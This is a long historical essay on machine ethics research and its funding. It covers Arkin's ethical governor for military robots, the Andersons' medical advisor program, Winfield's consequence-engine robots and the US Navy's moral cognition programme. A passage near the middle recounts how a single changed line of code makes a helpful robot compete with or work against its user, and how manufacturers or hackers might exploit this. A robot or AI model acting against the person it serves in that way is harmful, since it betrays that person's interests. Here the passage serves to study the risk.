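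Sixty-six per cent of participants wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, 32% wanted the same standards and 2% wanted lower ones. Fifty-nine per cent thought a robot should be able to refuse an unethical order, compared with 49% of policymakers. Moshkina and Arkin inferred that people cared more about a robot behaving ethically than about keeping it under human control. That may be too strong, since people who would let a robot refuse may be imagining one that correctly judges which orders are unethical. If an autonomous robot killed someone by mistake, 77% would hold senior military authorities significantly responsible, 71% the robot's designer and 41% the robot itself. Sixty-nine per cent also expected robots to make wars easier to start, which better conduct on the battlefield would not prevent.

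The survey gathered evidence about what people expect of a machine, but it seems to have had little influence on the design. Arkin's main report on the architecture came out the same year, with an earlier number in the laboratory's series than the survey report.

### Obligations and prohibitions

The architecture report was 117 pages long. Schneier (2008), in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, recommended it as fascinating to readers interested in security, and quoted Arkin's description of these first steps as "very preliminary". The design centres on the ethical governor, a software component that checks the robot's proposed action against coded constraints before the robot carries it out. Arkin named it after the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine running within safe limits.

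The laws of war, including the Geneva Conventions, prohibit certain actions on every mission. Rules of engagement, the orders on when and where a force may fight, add more prohibitions, as well as obligations. An obligation in this system is a human instruction to attack a certain kind of target under certain conditions. Programmers write each constraint as a logical statement that is true or false of the robot's current situation.

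Suppose the active prohibitions are F1 to Fn and the active obligations are O1 to Om. The governor allows lethal force only when

(F1, F2, … and Fn are all false) and (at least one of O1, O2, … Om is true).

One true prohibition therefore overrides any number of obligations, and if none of the statements is true, the robot holds fire. This rule is stricter than asking only whether an attack would be lawful. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) conceded that permission alone might conceivably be enough. They also required an obligation because it connects each use of force to an instruction that a particular person wrote and another accepted.

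An attack that passes this test must also be proportionate. The software estimates how much each available way of attacking would harm bystanders and looks for the least harmful one. If even that would cause too much harm relative to the target's importance, the software blocks the attack.

The team tested the governor on a simulated unmanned aircraft. One test was based on a September 2006 news report that the US military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban fighters at a funeral. The simulated aircraft finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, inside the area where its orders allow it to attack. For the demonstration, the aircraft's ordinary controller proposes an attack on any enemy it identifies. The governor then turns the available information into statements that the aircraft has identified the target, that the target is inside the permitted area, and that it is close to a cultural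 landmark. The orders require the aircraft to attack such a gathering, but the programmers had classed the cemetery as a landmark, and the laws of war protect cultural property. The governor therefore blocks the attack and reports the reason.

The software worked as designed, although the simulator had done the hardest part by supplying the facts. The governor also stopped the attack because of the cemetery rather than the funeral, so that prohibition would not have applied if the same mourners had gathered in an open field. An officer might have called off the strike because of the mourners or how the village would react, but the governor had no constraint for either.

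In another test, the aircraft found an enemy convoy between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The software ruled out every attack that would damage either building, then chose one that might kill the people in the taxi. It allowed that risk based on a table of how much civilian harm each level of military importance would justify. The team had made up the values for the demonstration. The Army's test of proportionality forbids losses that are "excessive" in relation to the expected military advantage, but it doesn't quantify how much loss a given advantage justifies. Anyone who fielded the system would have had to set the table's values, including how many civilian deaths would be acceptable to destroy a convoy.

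### Making someone accept responsibility

The philosopher Robert Sparrow had argued that fully autonomous weapons are unethical because someone must be responsible for a war crime, and it would be unjust to blame the commander for what the machine chose to do. Arkin responded with a second component, the responsibility advisor, which requires people to accept responsibility before the robot is deployed.

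The operator first enters a name, a military identity number and the date of their latest training, then selects a mission that a commander has already approved. The advisor presents the obligations one at a time in plain language, with news stories about similar cases. After accepting all the obligations, the operator reviews any prohibitions that have changed since that training. Finally, the operator types their name to take responsibility for the mission, and the advisor passes the constraints to the governor.

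The advisor also lets operators overrule the robot during a mission. One person can stop it from firing at any moment, using what Arkin described as a big red button. Making it fire against the governor's decision takes two people with separate authorisation, who must first read which constraints they would be breaking. The system then sends a message to military lawyers, and under the published design to international authorities too, which Arkin hoped would discourage illegal attacks. Arkin and colleagues did not recommend using this override and thought it might be wiser to leave it out, since a robot without it could err only by failing to fire.

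Andreas Matthias had described a "responsibility gap" that arises when a learning machine's behaviour changes in ways its operator cannot predict. The Georgia Tech team therefore kept opaque machine learning out of the ethical components. The constraints could change only between missions and in a form people could inspect, and the operator had to know about every change.

By 2009 the team had built only part of the advisor. In the published trial, an experimenter played an inexperienced user and confirmed that the right obligations and prohibitions appeared on the screen. Later experiments would have to test whether reading them made real operators obey the laws of war more often. The advisor would record who had accepted what, even if operators clicked through the screens without thinking, and this answers part of Sparrow's objection. But a record of acceptance does not make it fair to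 blame someone for an error they could not have foreseen. Arkin and colleagues admitted that it would be naive to claim the advisor solved every problem of responsibility.

### Guilt, and little other psychology

Almost everything in the governor comes from law, military orders and just war theory, the philosophical tradition behind the laws of war. Arkin explained why in a 2014 talk to Army researchers, reported in *Seeking the ethical robot* (McNally, 2014). "I don't know how to program a robot to be good", he said, but he did know how to add constraints that would make it refuse. This is fairly pure top-down design. In James Moor's terms, the governor falls somewhere between an implicit and an explicit ethical agent. It represents its rules explicitly and can cite them, but its designers decided in advance that prohibitions override obligations, so it never has to resolve a conflict of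 principle itself.

The ethical governor does not draw on the experiments on moral judgement that foundations and science agencies were funding in the same years. It has no counterpart to Joshua Greene's emotional alarm, and it does not take account of another person's beliefs or intentions, which Fiery Cushman's participants did consider.

The exception is the ethical adaptor, which changes the robot's behaviour after something has gone wrong. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin took his definition of guilt from Jonathan Haidt, who tied it to breaking moral rules, especially when this harms others. To calculate guilt, he used a mathematical model that the psychologists Dirk Smits and Paul De Boeck published in 2003. If an attack causes much more damage than predicted, the robot's simulated guilt rises, and it changes its behaviour to make a repetition less likely. *An ethical adaptor*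 (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) described a working prototype and demonstrated it in simulation. The adaptor copies one effect of guilt, that people become more careful after doing harm, but the robot does not feel anything.

Arkin argued that robots would behave better without emotions such as anger and fear, which cloud judgement in combat, but he gave them a form of guilt because moral emotions restrain people. The survey participants were inclined to agree, with 75% opposing anger in a military robot and 49% saying guilt would be useful. Human guilt, however, depends on more than damage. A soldier who took every precaution and still killed a bystander may feel terrible, yet most people would judge him differently from one who was careless. A mechanism that responds to unexpected damage treats the two alike. That may be enough to make a weapon more cautious, but it captures little of how people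 assign blame.

### Sharkey's objections

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, became one of the best-known critics of this research. He objected mainly that robots cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants. A sensor may detect a person, but the law does not define a civilian in terms that a program could apply, and soldiers often rely on common sense about what people are doing and why. Sharkey also regarded proportionality as a matter for human judgement, and doubted that anyone could properly be held accountable for a robot's mistakes. In "The evitability of autonomous robot warfare" (2012), he called for a ban on robots that choose and attack targets by themselves. He also argued that describing robots in human terms obscures the legal problems, an objection that readily applies to describing a weapon as having an artificial conscience.

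Arkin largely conceded the point about telling combatants from civilians. He listed it among the "daunting problems" and designed the governor on the assumption that someone would solve it. In the meantime, he would confine such robots to narrow tasks, such as guarding a perimeter, clearing rooms or countering snipers, in wars between states where they would be unlikely to meet civilians. He also counted on robots to hold fire when in doubt. He told the Army researchers that giving robots human moral reasoning any time soon was "not possible".

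These limits make the proposal safer, but they also weaken the case for it. The misconduct Arkin cited came from Iraq, where American troops were fighting insurgents who lived among civilians, and he would not have sent his robots into that kind of war. A robot has less abuse to prevent where civilians are rare. Clearing rooms is also an odd choice for a machine that needs to avoid civilians.

Arkin could point out that the Army already defines proportionality as a comparison of losses with military advantage, which a computer can at least attempt. But in 2014 he still listed both that calculation and the assessment of military necessity as open research questions. For accountability, he relied on the responsibility advisor.

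The two also disagreed about whether anyone could prevent autonomous weapons. Arkin called them inevitable without an international treaty, and cited cruise missiles and the Patriot missile defence system as already partly autonomous. Those examples are weaker than they look, because a system that shoots down incoming missiles does not have to decide whether a person is a civilian. They disagreed less about policy, since Arkin favoured a moratorium, though not a ban.

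Perhaps the most useful part of Arkin's work does not require an autonomous weapon. Arkin and colleagues noted that the responsibility advisor might also serve robots under remote control. A governor that could only block attacks could be used on these robots too, leaving the decision to fire with a person. Errors in identifying targets would still matter, but they could not cause the machine to start an attack.

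### A Navy report, and what became of the governor

While Arkin was at work, the Office of Naval Research funded a broader study of the same problems, *Autonomous Military Robotics* (2008), by Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney of California Polytechnic State University. It covered the robots' risks, ethics and design. They thought it sensible to aim for a robot that behaves at least as ethically as a soldier, a standard close to Arkin's, but considered even this daunting because it is hard to tell combatants from noncombatants. They also warned against introducing the robots too early.

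Lin, Bekey and Abney disagreed with Arkin about the design. They saw serious problems with both programmed rules and machine learning, and suggested a hybrid that might draw on the virtues of a good soldier. Until that became possible, they thought programming robots to follow the laws of war and the rules of engagement might be an acceptable substitute, which would make Arkin's governor a reasonable stopgap. The Navy officials who later funded research on moral cognition were more critical of coding rules.

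The Army does not appear to have put the governor into use. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that researchers on such projects hand in their work and "get little or no feedback". The Defense Department kept talking to him, which he took as a possible sign of interest in more research. He presented the work widely, including to an Army Science Board study of armed ground robots in April 2009, and published a book on it, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, the following month. The department issued a directive restricting autonomous weapons in 2012. In 2014, Arkin was still describing his architecture as a proof of concept that had passed tests in simulation.

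The ideas found wider use than the software. Arkin had hoped to extend the work on guilt to compassion and empathy in robots that care for children and elderly people. By 2014 the National Science Foundation was funding him to develop an ethical architecture for robots used in the care of people with Parkinson's disease.

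## Civilian science agencies and ethical robots in the United States and Europe

The National Science Foundation had supported machine ethics for most of a decade before it funded Arkin's work on robots for people with Parkinson's disease. Its first award to Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, began in January 2005, eighteen months before the Army's grant to Arkin. In Britain, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) later supported Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, whose robots predict the consequences of their actions before they move. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of no robots outside these two groups with even limited moral principles, because most researchers had worked only on theory or, like Arkin, in simulation.

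### Three awards for machine ethics

According to NSF's *SGER* (2005), named for a scheme of small exploratory grants, the 2005 award gave the Andersons and the computer scientist Chris Armen $110,631 over two years. The applicants argued that until recently a machine's actions had either mattered little, as with a calculator, or been supervised by a human operator, as on a car assembly line. They argued that with less supervision, people would need to count on some ethical behaviour from the machine itself. The team planned two prototype programs, a position paper, a website and that autumn's AAAI symposium, which the grant therefore helped to produce.

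A further $76,243 followed between September 2011 and May 2015. Designers usually block bad behaviour in an ad hoc way, and Michael Anderson's team argued in the abstract of NSF's *EAGER* (2011) that this can also rule out useful behaviour. They proposed a general program for discovering ethical principles in whatever domain a machine works in.

The third award, IIS-1449155, has the fullest statement of reasons. Grantome, a database of research grants, reproduces the abstract but gives no amount or dates. Anderson and Anderson (2015) thanked NSF for all three awards in *Toward ensuring ethical behavior from autonomous systems*, so the agency had made this one by then. Michael Anderson expected robots to work close to people in healthcare, driverless cars, and search and rescue. He argued that the robots would meet ethical problems their designers could not foresee, so they would need explicit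 principles to work from. He thought people would probably find such robots more acceptable and might let them do more kinds of work. He also expected the work to clarify ethical theory, since a programmer has to make a theory concrete.

These are an applicant's arguments, and NSF may have had narrower reasons for accepting them. The argument about acceptance appears in all three abstracts, but none includes a plan to study the people whose acceptance is in question. Support for that argument could come from surveys and experiments, a different kind of research that NSF was also funding.

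The two known amounts total $186,874, less than two-thirds of what the Army gave Arkin. The same programme officer, Ephraim Glinert, handled all three awards, so this line of research may have depended a good deal on one official's interest. Michael Anderson later recalled that most people regarded machine ethics as science fiction at the time. He and Susan Anderson kept to immediate, practical problems, hoping to persuade scientists that the subject was real.

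### From Bentham to Ross

The Andersons began with Jeremy, a program that followed Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism and was described in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006). For each person an action would affect, the user estimated how much pleasure or displeasure it would cause, on a scale from +2 to −2, and how likely that was, as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy multiplied the two numbers for each person and added the results. An action that would very likely please one person somewhat, and was somewhat likely to displease another a great deal, scored (0.8 × 1) + (0.5 × −2) = −0.2. The program recommended the action with the highest total.

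A machine can do these sums at least as well as a person. The team abandoned the theory because most ethicists reject some of its conclusions. For instance, it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

Anderson and colleagues turned instead to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who in 1930 listed seven prima facie duties, among them keeping promises, making amends for wrongs and avoiding harm. Ross left people to settle conflicts between the duties by intuition. Anderson and colleagues worried that this would let people rationalise whatever they felt like doing by claiming that the duty supporting it was the most important. They therefore adapted a procedure from John Rawls, who proposed going back and forth between judgements about particular cases and general principles until the two agree. In their version, a program finds a principle that fits cases on which ethicists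 agree, and the researchers then test it on further cases and revise it where it fails.

### One patient, three scores

The program MedEthEx advised health workers on a single type of dilemma. When a competent adult refused a treatment that a health worker had recommended, the worker had to decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

Each possible response to a patient who refuses treatment gets a score for each duty, from +2 if it fully satisfies the duty to −2 if it seriously violates it. In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of a long-standing religious belief that forbids medicine, although the drug would almost certainly cure an infection that will otherwise probably kill him. Ethicists agree that the professional should accept his refusal. In another case, a patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy because he has convinced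 himself, against clear evidence, that he doesn't have cancer. The treatment would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain, and ethicists agree that the professional should try again to persuade him.

| Case and response | Preventing harm | Bringing benefit | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic: try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Antibiotic: accept (correct) | −2 | −2 | +2 |
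| Chemotherapy: try again (correct) | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Chemotherapy: accept | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Accepting a refusal scores +2 for autonomy when the decision is fully autonomous and +1 when it is not. A fully autonomous decision requires enough understanding of the illness and enough freedom from outside pressure and from internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear. The man with cancer misunderstands his condition, so accepting his refusal scores +1.

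The 2005 proposal had promised a program that learned weights for the duties, but Anderson and colleagues decided that weights could not express how the duties relate, and these two cases are enough to show why. Suppose each duty had a fixed weight, H for harm, B for benefit and A for autonomy, and the program added up the weighted scores. Accepting the antibiotic refusal is better by 3 points on autonomy and worse by 4 on each of the other duties, so the correct answer requires 3A to be greater than 4(H + B). Trying again with the cancer patient is better by 2 points on harm and on benefit and worse by 2 on autonomy, so there H + B must be greater than A. If both were true, 3A would be greater than 4A, which is impossible for any positive weight.

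MedEthEx used inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that searches for rules covering every correct example and no incorrect one. The team gave it four cases with the right answers, and created four incorrect examples by swapping the actions. It learned that one response is preferable to the other if at least one of these conditions holds, where each figure is the preferred response's score minus its rival's:

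- autonomy is at least 3;
- harm is at least 1, and autonomy at least −2;
- benefit is at least 3, and autonomy at least −2;
- harm is at least −1, benefit at least −3, and autonomy at least −1.

Only a fully autonomous refusal can produce a difference of 3 on autonomy, so the professional always accepts such a refusal, even if the patient will die. Under the conditions, she challenges any other refusal only to prevent harm or secure a large benefit, which is in effect the principle that the Andersons later gave Nao.

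Anderson and colleagues emphasised that four training cases were enough to cover all 18 possible cases. This is less striking than it sounds, because the cases differ only in the harm at stake (three levels), the benefit (three levels), and whether the patient's refusal is fully autonomous. The program accepts all nine fully autonomous refusals. Of the other nine, it challenges seven and accepts two. A thoughtful nurse could write down a policy this simple, though she might take longer to find it and be less sure that it was consistent.

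People also make many of the moral judgments before the program runs. Whoever assigns the scores has to decide that a religious objection to medicine is fully autonomous, but that another training patient, who refused a drug because of false rumours about its safety, was not deciding autonomously. This distinction seems defensible. MedEthEx had an interface that asked users about the case and converted their answers into scores, using knowledge supplied by ethicists.

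### Why the Andersons asked ethicists

The team counted only experts' judgements as evidence. They took the correct answers from the work of the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from their own ethicist, whose views, they said, reflected a general consensus. MedEthEx would have given the same advice even if a survey had found that most patients wanted the doctor to keep arguing with the religious man.

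Susan Anderson defended this choice in an interview that Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) published as *Towards Moral Machines*. She had long objected to AI researchers' wish to reproduce human cognition and values. "We are not ideal beings!" she said, and argued that builders could do better than model human behaviour. This explains why two bodies of research that NSF supported in the same years had so little to do with each other. Joshua Greene used experiments to study how undergraduates reach moral verdicts, but the Andersons wanted to know which verdicts were correct.

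One problem with expert consensus is that it changes. Anderson and colleagues noted that the duty to respect autonomy reflects a recent shift away from paternalistic medicine. If they had trained the program on the consensus of an earlier generation of doctors, it might have learned to keep pressing the religious man until he gave in. Also, no outside panel checked the program's answers to the other 14 cases in the 2006 account. The team planned independent consultation for the 2011 award. For the later award, they planned an "Ethical Turing Test", which, like the Moral Turing Test, was named after Turing's proposal.

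Experts also agree on only some questions, which is partly why the Andersons chose medicine. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018), which describes a virtual and a physical version of the care robot planned under IIS-1449155, argues that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat one another. That is plausible for medication reminders but much less so for weapons, as Moshkina and Arkin's survey showed. An advisor such as MedEthEx can return a disputed case to its user, but a robot alone with a patient has to either act or wait.

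The Andersons' method produces a principle that people can read and challenge. In the interview they doubted that anyone could guarantee ethical behaviour from systems that learn in an opaque way from unvetted data, which describes much of the AI now in use. They may also have become more interested in what the public thinks. Their project website, Machine Ethics, lists work since 2020 on using public opinion in policy decisions.

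### A robot with a consequence engine

Winfield's group wrote a simple rule instead of having a program learn ethics, and concentrated on enabling the robot to predict outcomes well enough to apply the rule.

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, described a thought experiment in which a robot and a person are both heading for a hole. The robot carries a simulation of itself and its surroundings, which the team called a consequence engine. Before each move, the software rates the danger of each possible action to the robot and to the person, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal. If the robot stands still or turns left, it is safe, but the person falls in and scores 10. If it goes straight ahead, both fall in. If it turns right, it bumps into the person at low speed, which scores 4 for each but keeps the person out of the hole.

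Under the rule, the robot does whatever is safest for itself if every action leaves the person equally safe. Otherwise, it takes the action that is least dangerous for her. The robot therefore turns right. Winfield and colleagues noted that the rule resembles Asimov's First Law, under which a robot may not injure a human being or allow one to come to harm through inaction, but they did not claim that an ethicist would call the machine ethical.

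They tested the idea with e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena 220 by 180 centimetres. A virtual square 60 centimetres across served as the hole. The robot with the consequence engine was called A, after Asimov. A second robot, H, stood in for the human. H could not detect the hole and drove straight towards it. The simulator ran on a laptop at about 600 times real speed, so in the half-second between updates it could simulate about 300 seconds of movement, enough to look ten seconds ahead for about 30 actions.

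When A was alone in the arena, it avoided the hole in every run. With H present, A left its route each time and moved into H's path. H's ordinary obstacle avoidance then turned H away from the hole, and A went on to its goal. The rescue succeeded in every run, but it depended on H behaving as programmed, since a person might step over a small robot and into the hole.

### Two robots in danger

According to Winfield, the team felt the paper needed something more than "we built it and it works just fine". They added a second stand-in for a human, H2, and started both toward the hole from the same distance. Winfield (2014) gave the results of 33 runs in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*.

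| Outcome for the two endangered robots | Runs |
|---|---|
| A rescued both | 3 |
| A rescued one | 16 |
| A rescued neither | 14 |

A had time to save one of the two robots, but in 14 runs it saved neither. When the simulation predicted danger for H or H2, the software favoured moving towards that robot. When both were in equal danger, neither rescue had priority, so A started towards one, turned towards the other and arrived too late for either. Winfield called this dithering, though he later told a reader of his blog that "changing its mind" had been too human a description. The successes came mostly from chance. The robots' starting positions and timing were never exactly the same, so in some runs the software detected one danger slightly earlier, and A had already reached that robot when the other became urgent.

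Winfield and colleagues chose not to add a rule for choosing between H and H2, partly because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide on such a rule. That makes sense for a choice between a child and an adult, but H and H2 were identical. A rule telling A to pick either one and stick with it would probably have saved at least one robot nearly every time. Engineers could have added that rule without an ethicist, since saving one robot is clearly better than saving neither. The trial therefore showed the effect of a missing tie-breaker more than it showed anything about moral dilemmas. Michael Anderson made the same point in the 2021 interview when asked whether a machine might get stuck between two duties. He said it could choose either when time runs out, and quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark to Susan Anderson that "Ethics is what you do when you run out of time."

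### What the British council paid for

EPSRC's support went to Verifiable Autonomy, a project that the University of Liverpool led with partners in Sheffield and Bristol. UWE Bristol's *Verifiable Autonomy* describes the project's aim as building autonomous systems that are "verifiably correct", meaning engineers can rigorously check whether a system's decisions meet stated requirements. Bristol's part was to build robots that can behave ethically. In RoboticsTomorrow's *Bristol Robotics Laboratory to Research, Develop and Demonstrate Verifiably 'Ethical' Robots* (2014), Sandor Veres of Sheffield gave the example of a car that must either hit another car cutting across the street or brake so hard that the car behind cannot stop. Its software would have to calculate the outcomes of several actions quickly, roughly as Winfield's robot did in its arena.

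The announcement appeared in December 2014, some months after Winfield's group published the experiments with the hole. Their paper acknowledges only the German Academic Exchange Service, which supported Christian Blum, the student who programmed the robots, during his visit to Bristol. The British council's money is easier to trace in later work, in which Winfield and Dieter Vanderelst moved the consequence engine to Nao robots and called it an ethical layer.

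This later work also drew on a theory of human cognition, though not of moral judgement. According to the simulation theory of mind, people predict what others will do by simulating the other person's situation in their own minds. In *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, Winfield (2018) presented his robots' internal models as a computational version of that theory. The version is very limited so far. A's simulation assumed that H would continue in a straight line at the same speed and included nothing about what H knew, so A could not have distinguished a person who had seen the hole and was about to stop from one who had not seen it. Fiery Cushman's participants relied heavily on that kind of information when they judged other people.

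### How to turn an ethical robot

The council's grant also paid for an argument against building such machines. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) makes this argument using a scenario in which a woman is playing a shell game against a swindler, and her robot assistant can see which cup hides the ball.

For the experiment, two positions on the floor served as buttons, one correct and one incorrect. A red Nao played the human, who did not know which was correct, while a blue Nao did know. About once a second, the blue robot's software worked out which button the human was approaching and compared five options: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing at either. It assumed that the human would go wherever the robot pointed. It then scored each predicted outcome with the formula

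q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is the final distance, in metres, from the incorrect button. The score is close to 0 for someone standing on that button and close to 1 for someone a metre away. The software calculated one score for the human and another for the robot, and a single line of code determined how to use them.

| What the line of code maximised | Human heading for the correct button | Human heading for the incorrect button |
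|---|---|---|
| The human's score | Robot does nothing | Robot points to the correct button |
| The robot's own score | Robot takes the correct button and blocks the human | Robot takes the correct button |
| The human's score with a minus sign | Robot points to the incorrect button | Robot does nothing |

Changing that line turned a helpful assistant into a competitor, and adding a minus sign made it work against the person it was meant to help. Vanderelst and Winfield called the result "hardly surprising", because helping and harming someone both require knowing what she wants and what she is likely to do.

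They identified three ways this could happen outside a laboratory. A manufacturer might hide self-serving behaviour in its robots, much as Volkswagen cheated on diesel emissions. An owner or engineer might choose bad settings, deliberately or by mistake. Worst of all, hackers might change the rules for a whole fleet of driverless cars. Encryption would help, and so would making each robot check its rules against a secure server and operate without ethical behaviours if the check failed. But they doubted that either would stop a determined attacker. They concluded that the risks cast serious doubt on whether it is wise to put ethical decision-making into real robots on which people's safety depends. In Robohub's *why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, Winfield wrote that two years earlier he had thought the benefits outweighed the risks, but that he had since changed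 his mind.

An attacker who can rewrite a car's ethical rules can probably rewrite its steering too. Vanderelst and Winfield anticipated this objection, arguing that turning an ordinary robot into a weapon takes far more work, whereas an explicitly ethical robot concentrates its behaviour in a few rules that are easy to reverse. Their reply is partly right, but the danger in their demonstration came mostly from the robot's ability to predict what a person would do and to influence her, and a driverless car needs some of that ability to avoid pedestrians. In the 2014 trials, robot A used its consequence engine to keep itself out of the hole before it rescued anyone. Leaving out the ethical rule while keeping the prediction would remove the protection and most of the convenience for the attacker, but not the underlying capability. Their warning therefore supports securing such robots more strongly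 than it supports leaving ethics out of them.

### Later grants

EPSRC's next investment in Winfield's work was RoboTIPS, a five-year fellowship for Marina Jirotka, funded in 2019, with Winfield as co-investigator. It put more emphasis on investigating robots after something has gone wrong. The *project information* describes the main idea as an "ethical black box", which records what a social robot does so that investigators can find out why an accident happened. Such a recorder does not need to contain any moral principles.

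In Sweden, private foundations funded research on moral machines. The Wallenberg programme on AI, autonomous systems and software has a branch for the humanities and social sciences, which sponsored the philosopher Jakob Stenseke's doctorate at Lund University. *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025) proposed basing artificial moral cognition on virtue ethics, in which the guiding question is what a person of good character would do. In one of its seven papers, Stenseke places artificial virtuous agents in a tragedy of the commons, where each individual gains by overusing a shared resource that all need.

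Stenseke also analysed how a computer's limited time and memory constrain its ethical decisions. Winfield's group had run into this problem in practice, as their robot could compare only about 30 actions before it had to move. Stenseke argues that builders should work from the bottom up and closely study the human practice a machine will enter, including the parts unrelated to morality. A care robot designed this way would start from how a particular ward gives out medicine, who talks to whom about a refusal, and what else the nurses are doing at the time. The Andersons would presumably object that nurses sometimes behave badly and that a robot should not learn to do the same.

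In the United States, NSF (2025) awarded $399,999 to Julia Stoyanovich of New York University for a three-year project, starting that September, on building responsibility into engineers' technical education. The agency was still funding work on AI ethics, although this grant is for education rather than for building moral machines or studying moral judgement. One award is too little evidence to judge how those two subjects fared in the cuts to American science agencies in 2025 and 2026.

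## Why the US Navy began to fund moral cognition

In May 2014 three American universities announced that the Office of Naval Research (ONR) would pay them to study how people make moral judgements and how robots might do the same. The award was $7.5 million over five years, 25 times what the Army had given Ronald Arkin. The official in charge was Paul Bello, a cognitive scientist who ran ONR's programme in computational cognitive science and AI. He had explained his reasons most fully the year before, in the slides for his talk *Moral Machines in the Military Sphere*.

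### The argument in the slides

Bello spoke as a guest panellist at a conference of EUCog, a European network of researchers on cognitive systems. The slides are undated, but EUCog's page on the talk includes audience members' Twitter posts from 24 October 2013, including one by Alan Winfield. The page also describes Bello, perhaps jokingly, as the token representative of the US military.

He began by saying that the military had no foreseeable plan to remove people from decisions about lethal force. He thought the discussion should not focus on targeting, and pointed instead to disaster relief, first response, search and rescue, surveillance and medical robots. He also wanted to move past the debate about whether to build machines that can handle moral questions, because people were already building them.

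Bello made his core argument on a single slide near the end. He said that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapon systems, had created a clear need for the research. He called existing work "point solutions", meaning that each solved one narrow problem. Researchers had formalised regulations, rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but none of the resulting systems had anything like general moral competence or common sense. He concluded that researchers had to study, systematise and formalise the components of moral cognition: concepts, emotions, explanations, and reasoning and judgement. He wanted this work to involve moral psychologists, social neuroscientists, developmental psychologists and experimental philosophers, who use surveys and experiments to find out how ordinary people apply philosophical concepts. Their "hard-won insights" would shape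 and constrain the design of future systems.

The complaint about point solutions is a fair criticism of Arkin's ethical governor, which spared a funeral only because it took place in a cemetery. A programmer could add a rule about funerals, and then another for the next omission. But Bello's case depends on the rules never being complete, so that a robot needs some understanding of why a funeral matters. This is plausible, although knowing how officers make such a judgement would not by itself tell an engineer how to build a machine that can make it.

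His appeal to the directive is weaker. In *Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals*, an article for the news site Defense One, Tucker reported that the directive bars a semi-autonomous robot from engaging targets that an authorised operator has not already selected, even if the robot loses contact with the operator. Tucker took the policy to prohibit fully autonomous lethal robots. He also quoted the scholar Heather Roff, who complained that the Pentagon could field autonomous weapons without involving the Secretary of Defense, which suggests that senior officials could approve exceptions. Either way, a robot that may not choose its own targets needs less moral judgement about killing. The directive is also a policy on weapons, so it gives little reason to study robots that carry stretchers.

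The need to test autonomous systems may better explain the Navy's interest in moral cognition. Bello noted that the Pentagon wanted rigorous methods for evaluating advanced autonomy. Testing a robot's moral competence requires first deciding what moral competence consists of, though he did not state this link in the slides.

### The call for proposals

The directive cannot have been the original reason for the programme, because the Pentagon issued it in November 2012, after ONR had invited proposals. The Army's posting of the joint call, *Fiscal Year (FY) 2013 Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program* (2012), is dated 20 August. Applicants had to send short outlines, called white papers, by 9 October.

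The call was for the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), a Defense Department program that gives large multi-year grants to teams of universities. The Office of Naval Research's version of the call lists 23 topics, most of them in physics, materials or computing. The last is "Computational Foundations of Moral Cognition". Bello was its only topic chief, the official responsible for it, so he presumably wrote the description. The description does not mention any policy on autonomous weapons.

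Bello gave a scientific reason instead. New studies were converging on a complex account of moral cognition, in which people reason with everyday concepts of the mind, respond emotionally, and foresee the consequences of their actions. Other researchers were examining how people think about the self, freedom and responsibility. Once someone had organized these results, programmers could build them into a cognitive architecture, a computational theory of the representations and processes of human thought. Bello had found a military use for the kind of experiment that private foundations were funding out of interest in law and virtue.

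He wanted these architectures to support moral common sense, especially when rules such as the laws of war "don't adequately determine a unique course of action". Applicants had to plan a demonstration, for which he suggested situations with injured teammates, such as controlling damage on a ship or evacuating casualties from the front line.

This is a much better reason than the directive, as an example from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Rensselaer Professors Part of Team Funded To Teach Robots Right From Wrong* (2014) shows. A robot medic carrying urgently needed medication to a field hospital comes across a Marine with a broken thigh bone and has to decide whether to stop. If it stops, it must then decide whether to apply traction, which will cause him intense pain but without which he may bleed to death. A rule against attacking civilians does not help with either decision. Psychologists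 could find out what Marines would expect the robot to do and whether they would blame it for driving past, but they could not establish by experiment whether it ought to stop.

The description also contains a testable question, which Bello called an area of "intense interest". He wanted to know whether people can better trust a system that reproduces some of the variance in human moral judgement, and explains itself in commonsense terms, than one that follows a strict utilitarian calculation or a strict set of permissions and prohibitions. The source of the variance matters. People judge deliberate injuries differently from accidental ones, and a robot that did the same would be more discerning. But people also disagree with one another and change their minds, and a robot medic that copied this kind of variation might treat two identical casualties differently, which would give soldiers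 good reason to trust it less.

### From proofs to folk concepts

Bello had once worked on formal rules himself. For the 2005 AAAI symposium, he wrote a paper with Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord on using deontic logic to make robots trustworthy. The three explained the method more fully in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (2006), where they proposed that robots should perform only actions that they can prove permissible. At the time, all three belonged to the same laboratory at Rensselaer, and the Air Force's research laboratory in Rome, New York, helped pay for the work.

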